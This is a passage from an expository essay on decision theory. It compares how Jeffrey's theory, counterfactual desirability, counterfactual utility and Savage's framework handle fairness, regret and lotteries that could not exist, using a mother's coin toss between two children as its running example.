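for any positive a and any c that keeps cV(A) + 1 above zero for every A. The number a only changes the unit of desirability. But c changes the probabilities and also the relative sizes of the steps between desirabilities. The table shows the mother's values after we subtract 9.8, and then an alternative with a = 1 and c = 0.25.

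| What she might hear | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbie got it directly | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0.055 | −3.27 |
| The children got half each | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| Ben got it directly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.315 | 0.19 |
| Abbie won it in a fair toss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.19 |
| Ben won it in a fair toss | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.155 | 1.42 |

Both pairs of functions give the same ranking, including for every disjunction. But on the scale from a direct gift to Abbie to a direct gift to Ben, the second pair puts halving at 85 percent instead of 75 percent. If these five possibilities cover everything the mother cares about, her ranking fits any figure between 60 and 100 percent.

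The range narrows if she also cares about much better and much worse things, because cV(A) + 1 must be positive for those too. Suppose some are 1000 units better than T and others 1000 units worse, while the values and probabilities for the direct gifts stay the same. Then c lies between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of halving must be within 0.04 percentage points of 75 percent. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, the probabilities are unique, and desirability is an interval scale like von Neumann's.

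Joyce thinks nobody should have unbounded preferences. One reason is the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with ever larger and less likely prizes has infinite expected utility. Broome replies that we can't build such a gamble in Jeffrey's theory, because we would have to choose the probabilities ourselves. But he adds that nobody has given a clear account of what makes a person's preferences unbounded.

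In Joyce's own repair, the mother ranks propositions twice, by how much she would like to learn that they are true and by how confident she is that they are. The confidence ranking has its own axioms, one of which is that adding the same third possibility to two propositions doesn't change their order. C. Villegas proved in 1964 that a confidence ranking with the right properties fits exactly one probability function. Once that function is fixed, only the unit and zero of desirability are arbitrary.

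If we already have the mother's full ranking of news, one more answer is enough to determine c. Suppose she is equally confident that Abbie got the treat directly and that Ben won it in a toss. The alternative in the table gives these probabilities of 0.055 and 0.155, so it must be wrong. Any other nonzero c would also make them unequal, so c must be 0, and the utility of halving is again 0.75.

The repair drops the idea that a person's preferences reveal all her beliefs. Joyce has a good reason to drop it, since a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire can still think some events unlikely. He also argues that rival theories get unique probabilities by "smoke and mirrors". For any two events X and Y, they require two prospects such that the first is exactly as desirable if X happens as the second is if Y happens, and exactly as desirable if X doesn't happen as the second is if Y doesn't.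 Often no such prospects exist, just as some of von Neumann's lotteries don't.

### News and choices

Preferences between pieces of news are harder to observe than preferences between drinks. The mother can choose to halve the treat, but she can't choose "Abbie gets it directly, or Ben does" without picking one of the children, so the elicitor has to ask which news she would prefer and trust her answer. Schwarz accepts that these preferences are even less closely tied to choices than the ones von Neumann and Ramsey used.

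Offering people a choice can also change what they believe. Schwarz imagines a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone offered this choice could infer that at least one of the two would come about, so her choice would not reflect the beliefs she had before the offer. This problem also affects von Neumann's and Ramsey's approaches, but it is particularly serious for Jeffrey's theory, where the value of a disjunction depends on the person's current beliefs.

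Good news may also come from a bad choice. In an example Broome takes from the philosopher David Lewis, you and your twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you think alike, so you expect your twin to choose the same as you with probability 0.9. The news that you will be nice is then worth 4.5, and the news that you will be nasty only 1.6. But your choice has no influence on your twin's, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty.

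Most people conclude that you should be nasty, so Jeffrey's theory seems to give bad advice. Broome replies that it is still sound as a theory of how good things are, because it would be better for you if you acted nicely. Joyce also rejects it as a theory of choice but thinks every theory of choice needs its account of belief and desire. The objection matters little here, because an elicitor who wants to know how much the mother wants each outcome is asking how good she thinks it is.

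### Mongin and Baccelli against Bradley

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley uses an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory to reorganise decision theory as a whole. Mongin and Baccelli, the two critics of redescription from the previous section, doubt in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020) that Bolker's axioms are as modest as their defenders suggest.

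Bolker's theorem requires that we can always divide a proposition into narrower ones. Broome's example is going for a swim, which splits into swimming with and without cramp, and then into drowning and not drowning. The division never ends, so no proposition in the theory can describe just one possible world. Savage's theory also needs infinitely many states, but Mongin and Baccelli point out that other theorists have derived expected utility with finitely many. The finite versions of Bolker's theorem lack a uniqueness result.

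Mongin and Baccelli also find no reason to accept impartiality except that it helps to derive probabilities. Broome had already made the similar complaint that we can't explain why the axiom is plausible without assuming the averaging formula it is supposed to support. He thinks Savage's corresponding axiom is no better.

A less obvious drawback of averaging is that it excludes propositions with probability zero. If A is better than B and B has probability zero, the formula makes "A or B" exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to be worse. Game theorists often need such propositions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that excluding them is an advantage, because a theory shouldn't force people to rank things they are certain can't happen.

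This helps with measurement because the mother no longer has to rank impossible lotteries. But if she were certain that the grandmother never tosses coins, the theory would not assign a value to Ben's winning a toss, even though the mother could easily say how she would feel about it.

The last criticism concerns uniqueness. Bradley derives Savage's version of expected utility from his enriched theory, but his formula can rank acts differently if we change c. Mongin and Baccelli consider unbounded desirability an artificial solution, partly because it restricts the numbers rather than the preferences. They also object to Joyce's repair because decision theorists have traditionally derived beliefs from preferences alone.

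Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, accepts many of these points. He agrees that endlessly divisible propositions fit badly with a theory for people of limited abilities, especially if their preferences must also be complete, which is partly why he develops a theory of incomplete preferences. But he defends his derivation of Savage's theory. In 2007 he proved a theorem that needs no separate confidence ranking, using a version of Jeffrey's theory that adds conditionals to the propositions. He says the book could have used this theorem instead of Joyce's. Bradley and Stefánsson have since extended the approach to counterfactuals.

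Bradley's theorem answers the objection about uniqueness, but it doesn't independently justify impartiality. An elicitor needs the theorem less than Bradley does. The elicitor already has to ask the mother which news she would rather hear, so he loses little by also asking which she thinks is more likely.

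## The fourth view: let value depend on what could have happened

Jeffrey's theory lets the mother value the news that Ben won a fair toss above the news that he got the treat directly, but it doesn't explain why she would. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, look for the explanation in the fact that Abbie would have got the treat if the coin had landed the other way.

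### Adding counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory

Bradley and Stefánsson present Diamond's problem as a choice between two patients, Ann and Bob, who equally need a hospital's only kidney. Jeffrey's formula fails in the same way as expected utility if it averages over just two results, Ann getting the kidney and Bob getting it. Counting "Ann gets the kidney in a lottery" as a separate result avoids this failure, but Bradley and Stefánsson think a theory should also explain what about the lottery makes such a result fair, not just call it fair.

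Their answer is that the patient who lost had a chance, meaning he would have got the kidney if some random event had turned out differently. To state this, we need counterfactual conditionals. Indicative ones, such as "if the coin landed tails, Ben got the treat", are useless to the mother once she has seen the coin land heads, yet she still cares what would have happened on tails. Jeffrey had tried to add counterfactuals to his theory and came to expect that nobody could.

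Bradley and Stefánsson do this by changing what counts as a possibility. Jeffrey treats a possibility as a single possible world, whereas they treat it as a list containing the actual world, followed by the world that would be actual under each of several suppositions. If the only supposition is that the coin lands tails, the possibilities form a grid. Each row is a way things might actually be, and each column is a way things would be if the coin landed tails. The fact that Abbie got the treat is a set of rows, and "Ben would get it on tails" is a set of columns. The mother gives every cell a probability and a utility, and the desirability of any set of cells is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. This has the same form as Jeffrey's formula, so Bolker's theorem still applies.

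### Both sides of the coin

In the original example, the mother tosses the coin whatever she decides. If it lands heads and Abbie gets the treat, the only difference between a direct gift and a fair toss is what would have happened on tails. We can therefore write her values like this:

| Who gets the treat | Who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
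| Abbie | Abbie | 8 |
| Abbie | Ben | 10 |
| Ben | Ben | 10 |
| Ben | Abbie | 12 |

These are the numbers we used when we wrote fairness into the outcomes, so the toss is again worth 11. But here they follow from the rule that a result is worth 2 more if the other child would have got the treat had the coin landed the other way.

The same method works for the Allais choices, where the counterfactual is that a different choice would certainly have won something. Bradley and Stefánsson count handling both cases with one method as an advantage over Broome, who adds regret to the outcomes in the Allais case and fairness in the other. They admit their explanation is partial, because they don't say why people should care about what could have been. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (2015), Stefánsson applies the same theory to ethics and argues that it captures common intuitions about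 fair chances better than classical decision theory does.

However, knowing that someone could have won is not enough to know how large their chance was. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 99 times out of 100. If it lands heads and Abbie wins, it is still true that Ben would have won on tails. But his chance was only 1 in 100, and the mother's fairness bonus of 8p(1−p) is about 0.08, compared with 2 for a fair coin. Bradley and Stefánsson could include the coin's bias among the facts about the world, but then the mother's values depend on the chance itself as well as on the counterfactual. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* defends a principle that applies directly to chances. Under this principle, other things equal, it is better to raise the survival chance of whoever is more likely to die.

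### What ordinary expected utility adds

Bradley and Stefánsson also work out what must be added to their theory to recover ordinary expected utility. They distinguish two ideas that other writers tend to treat as one. Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. Separability, the idea behind the independence axiom, is the view that the value of what would happen if a coin landed heads doesn't depend on what would happen if it landed tails. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence on the grounds that a lottery's prizes are mutually exclusive. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is an argument for actualism rather than separability, and they show that neither actualism nor separability implies the other.

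Someone can accept separability and reject actualism. Imagine a mother who wants things to go Ben's way in as many possibilities as she can. Even after Abbie has won on heads, she is glad that Ben would have won on tails. Her wish for Ben to win on tails doesn't depend on who gets the treat on heads. She ranks a direct gift to Ben above the toss and the toss above a direct gift to Abbie. Expected utility allows this ranking, even though she cares about things that didn't happen.

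The reverse is also possible. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes and you care only about whether you actually win it. You would still like to hear that you would win by opening the left box, because you would then know where the prize is. But if you already know that the right box is empty, you learn nothing new. So the value of one counterfactual depends on the other, even though only the actual result matters to you.

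Their main theorem assumes that if a supposition is true, what would happen under it is what does happen. Desirability is then an expected utility if and only if three conditions hold:

- **Separability.** The value of a full list of what would happen under each supposition is the sum of the values of its items.
- **Restricted actualism.** If the coin didn't land tails, it doesn't matter what would have happened on tails.
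- **Supposition independence.** Whether the coin lands tails gives no information about what would happen if it did.

Together, these conditions imply that what would have happened otherwise doesn't affect the value of what did happen. The mother disagrees, because Abbie getting the treat on heads is worth 10 or 8 to her, depending on who would have got it on tails.

Separability also restricts people's beliefs. It implies that what would happen under one supposition is probabilistically independent of what would happen under another. This is false for the two boxes, and also for the treat when the grandmother allots it. Suppose the grandmother tosses a coin whether or not she uses it to decide, and that if she does use it, Abbie wins on heads. On the mother's earlier probabilities, the chance that Abbie would get the whole treat on tails is 0.1, because she would get it then only if the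 grandmother gave it to her directly. But if the mother learns that Abbie would get the whole treat on heads, this chance rises to 0.1/0.3, or one third.

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rational people needn't maximise expected utility. Defenders of expected utility can reply that the formula is meant for evaluating options, each of which settles what happens however the coin lands, and not for evaluating news about what someone else may do. This seems a fair answer to the point about beliefs, but it doesn't answer the point about values, because the mother's own options already violate actualism. Defenders would have to count fairness as part of the actual outcome, as Broome does, or accept that the formula doesn't cover her case.

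### Utilities over all potential outcomes

Stefansson (2014), in *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, argued that the most common alternatives to Jeffrey's theory can't be extended to counterfactuals in the same way. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, found a different way to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They start from a framework that statisticians use to study cause and effect. If a doctor can either withhold a drug (decision 0) or give it (decision 1), each patient has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is what would happen without the drug and Y(1) is what would happen with it, and we only ever observe one of them.

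A standard utility depends on the decision and the outcome that follows it. A counterfactual utility, written ũ(d; y₀, y₁), may also depend on what would have followed the other decision. For example, a doctor who believes in "first, do no harm" might consider killing a patient who would have lived worse than failing to save one who would have died.

Koch and colleagues use complete descriptions that include the decision, the outcomes under every possible decision, and the person's background characteristics. They consider preferences over all probability distributions on such descriptions. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, now applied to these descriptions, the preferences satisfy the usual axioms if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some counterfactual utility, which is again unique except for its unit and zero.

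Adding one more axiom recovers standard utilities. Suppose two distributions fix the same decision and the same background characteristics, and give the outcome of that decision the same probabilities. The person must then be indifferent between them, even if they differ in what would have happened under other decisions. This axiom plays the same role as Bradley and Stefánsson's ethical actualism.

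### Two revolvers and a bail hearing

The paper answers an objection by two statisticians at Columbia University. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who has to play with one of two revolvers. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. The player starts with the first and can switch. Suppose we apply a "do no harm" rule that counts a life saved by switching as +½ and a death caused by switching as −1. If the revolvers are independent, the possibilities are:

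| With the first revolver | With the second revolver | Probability | Utility of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +½ |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected utility of switching is ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so following the rule means keeping the more dangerous revolver, which is absurd.

Koch and colleagues reply that preferring the option with the lower success rate can be reasonable in another case with the same numbers. Suppose a judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, and 5/6 of people avoid rearrest after release, compared with 6/7 under bail. If a person's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge might think it much worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to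 prevent it, and therefore prefer release.

This shows that the rule isn't always absurd, but the judge doesn't need a counterfactual utility to reach that decision. Bail raises the share of people who avoid rearrest by only 1/42, so a standard utility that subtracts a little more than 1/42 for coercion would also rank release higher.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't reject the rule in every case either. They describe a snakebite for which the current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, while a new one fails in the 1/7 who have another, independent condition. The arithmetic is the same as with the revolvers, but switching would kill particular people whom the current antidote would have saved, and they accept that someone might refuse to switch for that reason. There are no such people in the revolver case, because the outcome depends on the spin of the cylinder.

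They therefore propose treating each revolver's outcome as a probability of survival and applying the rule to those probabilities. Switching raises the probability from 5/6 to 6/7, which is worth ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84, so the player switches.

Koch and colleagues object that we can carry out this proposal in more than one way. If we write 1 for survival and 0 for death, the original rule gives switching the utility ½(1−y₀)y₁ − y₀(1−y₁). Substituting the probabilities y₀ = 5/6 and y₁ = 6/7 gives −1/21 again. They also show that, under mild conditions and with only two decisions, rules of this kind recommend the same decision as some rule without counterfactuals. That seems right for the revolvers, but it removes the special concern about harm. Finally, the proposal can violate independence even for complete descriptions, because it calculates probabilities and then applies a curved or kinked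 function.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also say that a utility that depends on unrealized outcomes can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their example is a person who values any lottery at 10% less than its expected utility because she dislikes uncertainty. If $100 has a utility of 1, she values a 0.6 chance of $100 at 0.54. Suppose she instead has an even chance of $100, and otherwise gets a ticket with a 0.2 chance of it. Her overall chance is the same, but she values this at 0.531 because she discounts the ticket and then the whole lottery, which violates the reduction axiom. The example doesn't involve the outcomes of other decisions, so Koch and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

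### Regret

Counterfactual utilities also include regret theory, which several economists proposed in the early 1980s. In the version by David Bell that Koch and colleagues use, someone who gets x when the other option would have paid y has the utility

x + 1 − e^(−λ(x−y))

where λ is a positive number. The last part is positive if she did better than the alternative (rejoicing) and negative if she did worse (regret), and regret is always larger than rejoicing for the same difference.

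Koch and colleagues apply this to a version of the Allais paradox that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested. Most people prefer $3000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4000 to a 25% chance of $3000. The second pair is just the first pair with every chance divided by four, so these choices violate independence. If separate draws settle the lotteries and λ is 0.003, the theory gives the popular choices:

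| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| $3000 for certain | 2985 |
| 80% chance of $4000 | 1580 |
| 20% chance of $4000 | −820 |
| 25% chance of $3000 | −23,664 |

The fit requires a very strong dislike of regret. With this λ, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4000 feels as bad as losing about $163,000. Even with the smallest λ that produces both choices, about 0.0023, the same outcome feels as bad as losing more than $10,000.

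These preferences satisfy independence for complete descriptions. Because the descriptions include which option she chose, dividing the chances by four no longer mixes both options with the same third thing, so the axiom no longer requires her to rank the second pair like the first. Baccelli and Mongin complain that redescription saves an axiom by making it inapplicable. That complaint holds here too, although Koch and colleagues at least fix in advance what a description contains.

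### Treatments that beat each other in a circle

A second objection concerns transitivity. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three ways of treating latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet active. They number the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
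| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one is better for at least as many patients as it is worse for. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 1/2 to 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 1/2 to 2/3. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 2/3 to 5/6. The exact shares depend on how each patient would respond to each option. If the doctor starts with no treatment, she will switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

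The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients benefit but ignores how much they benefit. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can't produce a cycle. But the ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. If the six results are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. So someone first has to measure how much people want each result, which is what von Neumann designed his method to do.

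Koch and colleagues reply that the preferences are transitive for complete descriptions. Giving no treatment when the alternative was strong antibiotics isn't the same as giving none when the alternative was weak ones, so the three comparisons don't form a cycle. This is correct, but the doctor still has to choose one treatment, so we need a way to convert preferences over complete descriptions into preferences between treatments. They describe two, which they call projections.

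The menu-dependent projection compares each option only with the others available at the time. Regret theory does this for pairs of options, and Sawant and Stensrud's cycle arises in the same way. If the same utility applies to every pair, this projection avoids cycles for all lotteries, however they are correlated, only if ũ is an ordinary utility plus an amount that doesn't depend on which option the person picks. Regret then has no effect on her choices.

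The context-dependent projection fixes the full set of options at the start and gives each one a single value, which may depend on the potential outcomes of all the others. The doctor then picks the available option with the highest value, so her choices can't form a cycle. But her choice between two options may depend on an unavailable third option. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, a certain win is better than an even chance of winning if the unavailable option has a 1/4 chance of winning, but worse if that chance is 3/4.

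This projection can also violate independence when outcomes are plain. In a variation on the example, a certain win is worth 3/4, a 1/4 chance of winning is worth 5/8, and an even chance is worth 1/2. Mixing the certain win with the 1/4 chance in the proportion one to two gives an even chance. Since the certain win is worth more than the 1/4 chance, independence requires the even chance to be worth more than the 1/4 chance too, but here it is worth less.

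Consistent choices also needn't be sensible. Suppose we value each tuberculosis treatment by the average number of alternatives it beats, and assume that a patient's potential outcomes are independent. Giving no treatment then scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. This ranking has no cycle, but it puts first the only option under which patients die within the year.

### What data can show

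Even a doctor who knows her counterfactual utility may be unable to tell which decision it favours. A trial can show that 5/6 of people survive the old treatment and 6/7 survive the new one, but not how many would survive both, because each person receives only one. With the utilities from the revolver example, switching to the new treatment could be worth anything from −5/84 to +1/84, so the trial doesn't determine whether she should switch. The value is lowest if nobody would die under both treatments, and highest if everyone who would die under the new one would also die under the old one.

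One response is to compare decisions by their worst case within this range, which may be too cautious or give no clear answer. The other is to use only additive utilities, which are sums of separate terms, each depending on the decision and on just one potential outcome:

ũ(d; y₀, y₁, …) = u₀(d; y₀) + u₁(d; y₁) + …

The expected value of such a sum depends only on how common each outcome is under each treatment, which we can learn from a trial. Koch and Imai proved in 2025 that these additive utilities are the only counterfactual utilities whose expected value we can always calculate from such data. The new paper shows that people have additive utilities if their preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and they don't care how the potential outcomes are correlated.

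Additive utilities leave out much of what counterfactual utilities were meant to capture. A patient is harmed if they die and would otherwise have lived, and a sum of separate terms can't represent that combination. With only two possible decisions, an additive utility always recommends the same one as some standard utility, but with three or more it can express preferences that no standard utility can.

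### Does this explain the mother's coin toss?

Koch and colleagues don't discuss Diamond's example, but we can apply their theory to it. They allow randomized policies, so we could model the toss as a policy that gives the treat to Abbie or Ben with equal probability. In their theory, the value of a policy is always the average of the values of the decisions it may lead to, so the toss has a value of 9, the average of the direct gifts. This model can't represent her preference for the toss.

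We could instead treat letting the coin decide as a third decision. Suppose the coin lands heads. The treat would then go to Abbie if the mother let the coin decide, and to the child she chose if she gave it directly. These potential outcomes are the same whichever decision she makes. So if Abbie gets the treat, a toss and a direct gift differ only in the label of the decision. Koch and colleagues say that their theory ranks distributions and not labels, but their utilities can depend on the label, for example to include a decision's cost. If the mother's utility is 8 for giving the treat to Abbie, 10 for giving it to Ben, and 10 or 12 for letting the coin decide, depending on which child gets the treat, the toss is worth 11. But this is a standard utility, which ignores what would have happened under other decisions.

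If the label may not matter, a counterfactual utility can still fit her choices:

| Decision | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Give the treat to Ben | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Let the coin decide | 10 | 12 | 11 |

With these numbers, however, giving the treat directly to Abbie is as good as a fair toss whenever the coin lands heads. The mother would be pleased that the treat went to the child the coin favoured, even if she had ignored the coin and given Ben no chance. The numbers fit her choices, but only by making value depend on whether the treat matches the coin, rather than on whether both children had a chance.

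So the theory can represent the mother's preference, but it explains her concern for fairness only by labelling the decision, which makes it a version of the second view. In the theory, value depends on what would have happened if she had decided differently and the coin had landed the same way. But Ben's chance depends on what would have happened if she had made the same decision and the coin had landed differently. Bradley and Stefánsson use this second counterfactual. Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal would also work, because it treats the toss as giving each child a probability of one half, and a utility for probabilities can include a fairness bonus. But this gives up independence, as the first view does.

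Measuring such a utility would also take more than the mother's choices. If she ranks only policies for a single situation, we can add any amount to all the heads values and a different amount to all the tails values without changing her ranking. In the last table, adding 1 on heads and subtracting 1 on tails would make both results of the toss worth 11. Koch and colleagues' theorem rules this out only because it requires her to rank every distribution over complete descriptions, including one in which a fair coin decides and Ben is certain to win.

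## Whether lotteries that could not exist can be ranked

We can't expect the mother to rank a fair toss that Ben is certain to win, because no such toss could exist. But people have preferences among many options they will never face, and every method of measuring utility relies on some of those preferences. The four views differ over which comparisons of unavailable options a theory may require, and the answer depends on why an option is unavailable.

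Many options are never on offer. The mother can't choose between Ben winning a fair toss and a direct gift to Ben, because she can't choose who wins the toss. But either could happen, she knows what each would be like, and she prefers the first. Only someone who thinks preferences are nothing more than choices would object to asking her which she prefers, and on that view there would be no separate preferences for choices to reveal.

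### Policies that use facts nobody knows

Some options can be imagined but not carried out. A doctor might want to give a new drug only to patients who would survive with it and die without it, but she can't identify them because she never sees both results for the same patient. Koch and colleagues still ask people to rank such policies, which they call oracle policies, because these rankings express preferences about counterfactuals that rankings of feasible policies may not reveal.

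They also ask people to compare policies across different populations, as a government might if it could afford a programme in only one of two cities. If someone ranks policies for a single population and we don't know her beliefs, we can't tell whether a high value means that she thinks a result is likely or that she wants it very much.

The doctor can imagine following an oracle policy and say how much she would like to. In the treat example, though, such a policy can be contradictory. Suppose the mother could foresee how the coin will land. If it will land heads, she gives the treat directly to Ben, and if it will land tails, she lets the coin decide, and Ben wins. The utilities that depend on the decision's label are 10 for a direct gift to Ben and 12 for Ben winning when the coin decides, so this policy is worth 11. But Abbie never had a chance, so the mother would value it at 10, like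 any other way of making sure that Ben gets the treat. "Let the coin decide" no longer describes a fair toss, and if we insist that it does, we are asking her to rank something that nobody could imagine.

### Savage's constant acts

In Savage's theory, a person ranks acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state of the world. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage also assumes, without listing it among his postulates, that for every consequence there is a constant act, which has that consequence in every state. He can derive probabilities with only two constant acts, one better than the other, but he needs one for each consequence to derive utilities.

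A broader assumption, which Broome named the rectangular field assumption, also covers mixed acts. Under it, any consequence can go with any state, in any combination. This requires people to rank some very strange acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin.

The problem arises in Savage's own examples. A man finds five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is good and he adds it, he gets a six-egg omelet. The constant act for this consequence would have to give him a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten, which Gaifman and Liu call miraculous. In another example, a woman going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both. One constant act would have to give her the pleasure of a swim with her friends while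 she sits on the beach holding the racquet.

In 1971 the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage. Savage replied that such acts are something like construction lines in geometry, and that people can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. This seems a fair answer for the omelet, since we can imagine a miracle. It is less convincing for life insurance. A woman who buys a policy cares about her family having the money if she is dead. An act that led to "she is dead and her family has the money" in a state where she is alive would be contradictory, whereas a construction line can be drawn.

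Fairness raises the same problem as the life insurance example. The table shows what happens if we try to assign three outcomes for Ben to the two sides of the coin.

| Outcome for Ben | Can it happen on both heads and tails? | Can it happen on tails if Abbie has the same outcome on heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gets the treat | Yes | Yes |
| Ben gets the treat without any chance process | Yes | No, because the coin decides |
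| Ben wins the treat in a fair toss | No, because Abbie has no chance | Yes |

Plain outcomes satisfy the rectangular field assumption. Outcomes that include how they came about can violate it, because a direct gift can come only from a constant act and winning a fair toss can come only from a mixed one.

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts if we limit it to acts with finitely many consequences, which are enough for ordinary decisions. They measure a consequence's utility only in the states where it occurs, using an act that yields it there and leaves things as they are elsewhere. We can then measure how much the man wants a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, without imagining one made with a rotten egg. But the same consequence may then have different utilities in different states.

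This repair works for the omelet but not for the treat. To measure how much the mother wants Ben to win a fair toss on tails, we would need an act in which he does so on tails and nobody gets a treat on heads. But then Abbie couldn't have won, so the toss wouldn't have been fair between the children. With plain outcomes the act is possible, but Gaifman and Liu keep the sure-thing principle, which the mother violates. She would rather Ben got the treat on tails if Abbie gets it on heads, by 11 to 8, and would rather Abbie got it on tails if Ben gets it on heads, by 11 to 10.

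### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Broome distinguishes two senses of "prefer". In the decisional sense, a person prefers what she ought to choose, and in the valuational sense she prefers what would be better. We judge how good things are to help us make decisions, but he thinks these judgments need not lead immediately to a decision. A government may have to work out how good various alternatives would be for people before it is ready to decide anything. A preference in the valuational sense is not flawed just because nobody could ever act on it.

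Broome also has an argument that a theory of rationality needs such preferences. It uses the example of Maurice, whose preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering stop being circular if staying at home counts as two outcomes, depending on what else was on offer. As Mamou sets it out, Maurice's ranking from best to worst is then:

1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. going to Rome
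3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

By transitivity, Maurice must prefer the first to the last. He could never reveal this preference by choosing, because the two belong to different occasions. But if we ignore it, transitivity puts no limit on what he may choose. Including it lets us ask whether it is reasonable, and Broome thinks rationality may require Maurice to be indifferent between the two.

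Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) directs this argument at moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. They can't criticise Maurice for preferring one way of staying at home to the other. Broome concludes that they have to accept any pattern of choices.

One objection is that this requires people to have far too many preferences. If we describe each of three options together with its alternative, we get six outcomes and 15 pairs of them, but someone could face only three of these pairs as choices. With ten options, there are 4005 pairs and 45 possible choices. Mamou finds it implausible that Maurice must make such comparisons before we accept his description of the options. Mamou allows that preferences in thought experiments may be evidence that someone is rational, but denies that they can establish it.

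Bolker's more basic objection, quoted in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, is that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries that they feel cannot occur. The essay proposes a rule called austerity, which says that a theory should leave out whatever the person is certain won't happen. This rule seems too strict for the mother's case. Once the coin has landed heads, she is certain that it didn't land tails, yet she still cares that Ben would have won if it had. In the discussion below the essay, its defenders accept that a strong form of austerity excludes some counterfactuals. They suggest that when we say someone should have acted differently, we often mean that she should do so next time. That may be true of someone who looked for money in the wrong one of two rooms, but the mother's concern for Ben's chance isn't about the next treat.

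Broome's defence therefore seems right for anything that could be true, even if nobody could choose it, but it doesn't extend to contradictions. We have to consider the ways something could come about to judge how good it would be, and a contradiction has none. Broome himself leaves the contradictory proposition out of the ranking in his account of Jeffrey's theory.

### Keeping only the possible lotteries

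A theorist might respond by asking only about lotteries that could exist. Continuity then fails, as we saw, but we might still hope for a rough scale. How much we can measure depends on what the person cares about. If she cares that no chance process was involved, there are no possible lotteries between outcomes with that feature. If she cares that an even coin decided, the only possible lottery is the 50-50 one.

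Suppose we assign utility 0 to Abbie winning an even toss and utility 1 to Ben winning one. The mother values these outcomes at 10 and 12. She values a picnic for both children at 11.2 and a trip to the zoo for both at 11.5, so their correct utilities are 0.6 and 0.75. The only lottery we can offer her is the even toss, which she values at 11. She prefers each outing to it, so we learn only that their utilities lie between ½ and 1.

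Ramsey built a fine scale from even chances alone by repeatedly finding midpoints. Here we can find only the first midpoint. Suppose a larger treat for the children to share is exactly as good to her as the toss, so its utility is ½. To find what has utility ¾, we need an even chance of either the shared treat or Ben winning a fair toss. But we can only arrange for a fair toss to take place, and Abbie may win it. So the two children's wins are equally likely in any lottery we can set up. We can learn that their average value is 11, but not that they are worth 10 and 12.

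Lotteries with other chances don't help, because winning with a quarter chance isn't the same outcome as winning with an even chance. Suppose the elicitor already has a scale for other things and can place whole lotteries on it. For each chance p that Ben wins, he gets one equation:

p × U(Ben wins with chance p) + (1−p) × U(Abbie wins when Ben's chance is p) = value of the lottery

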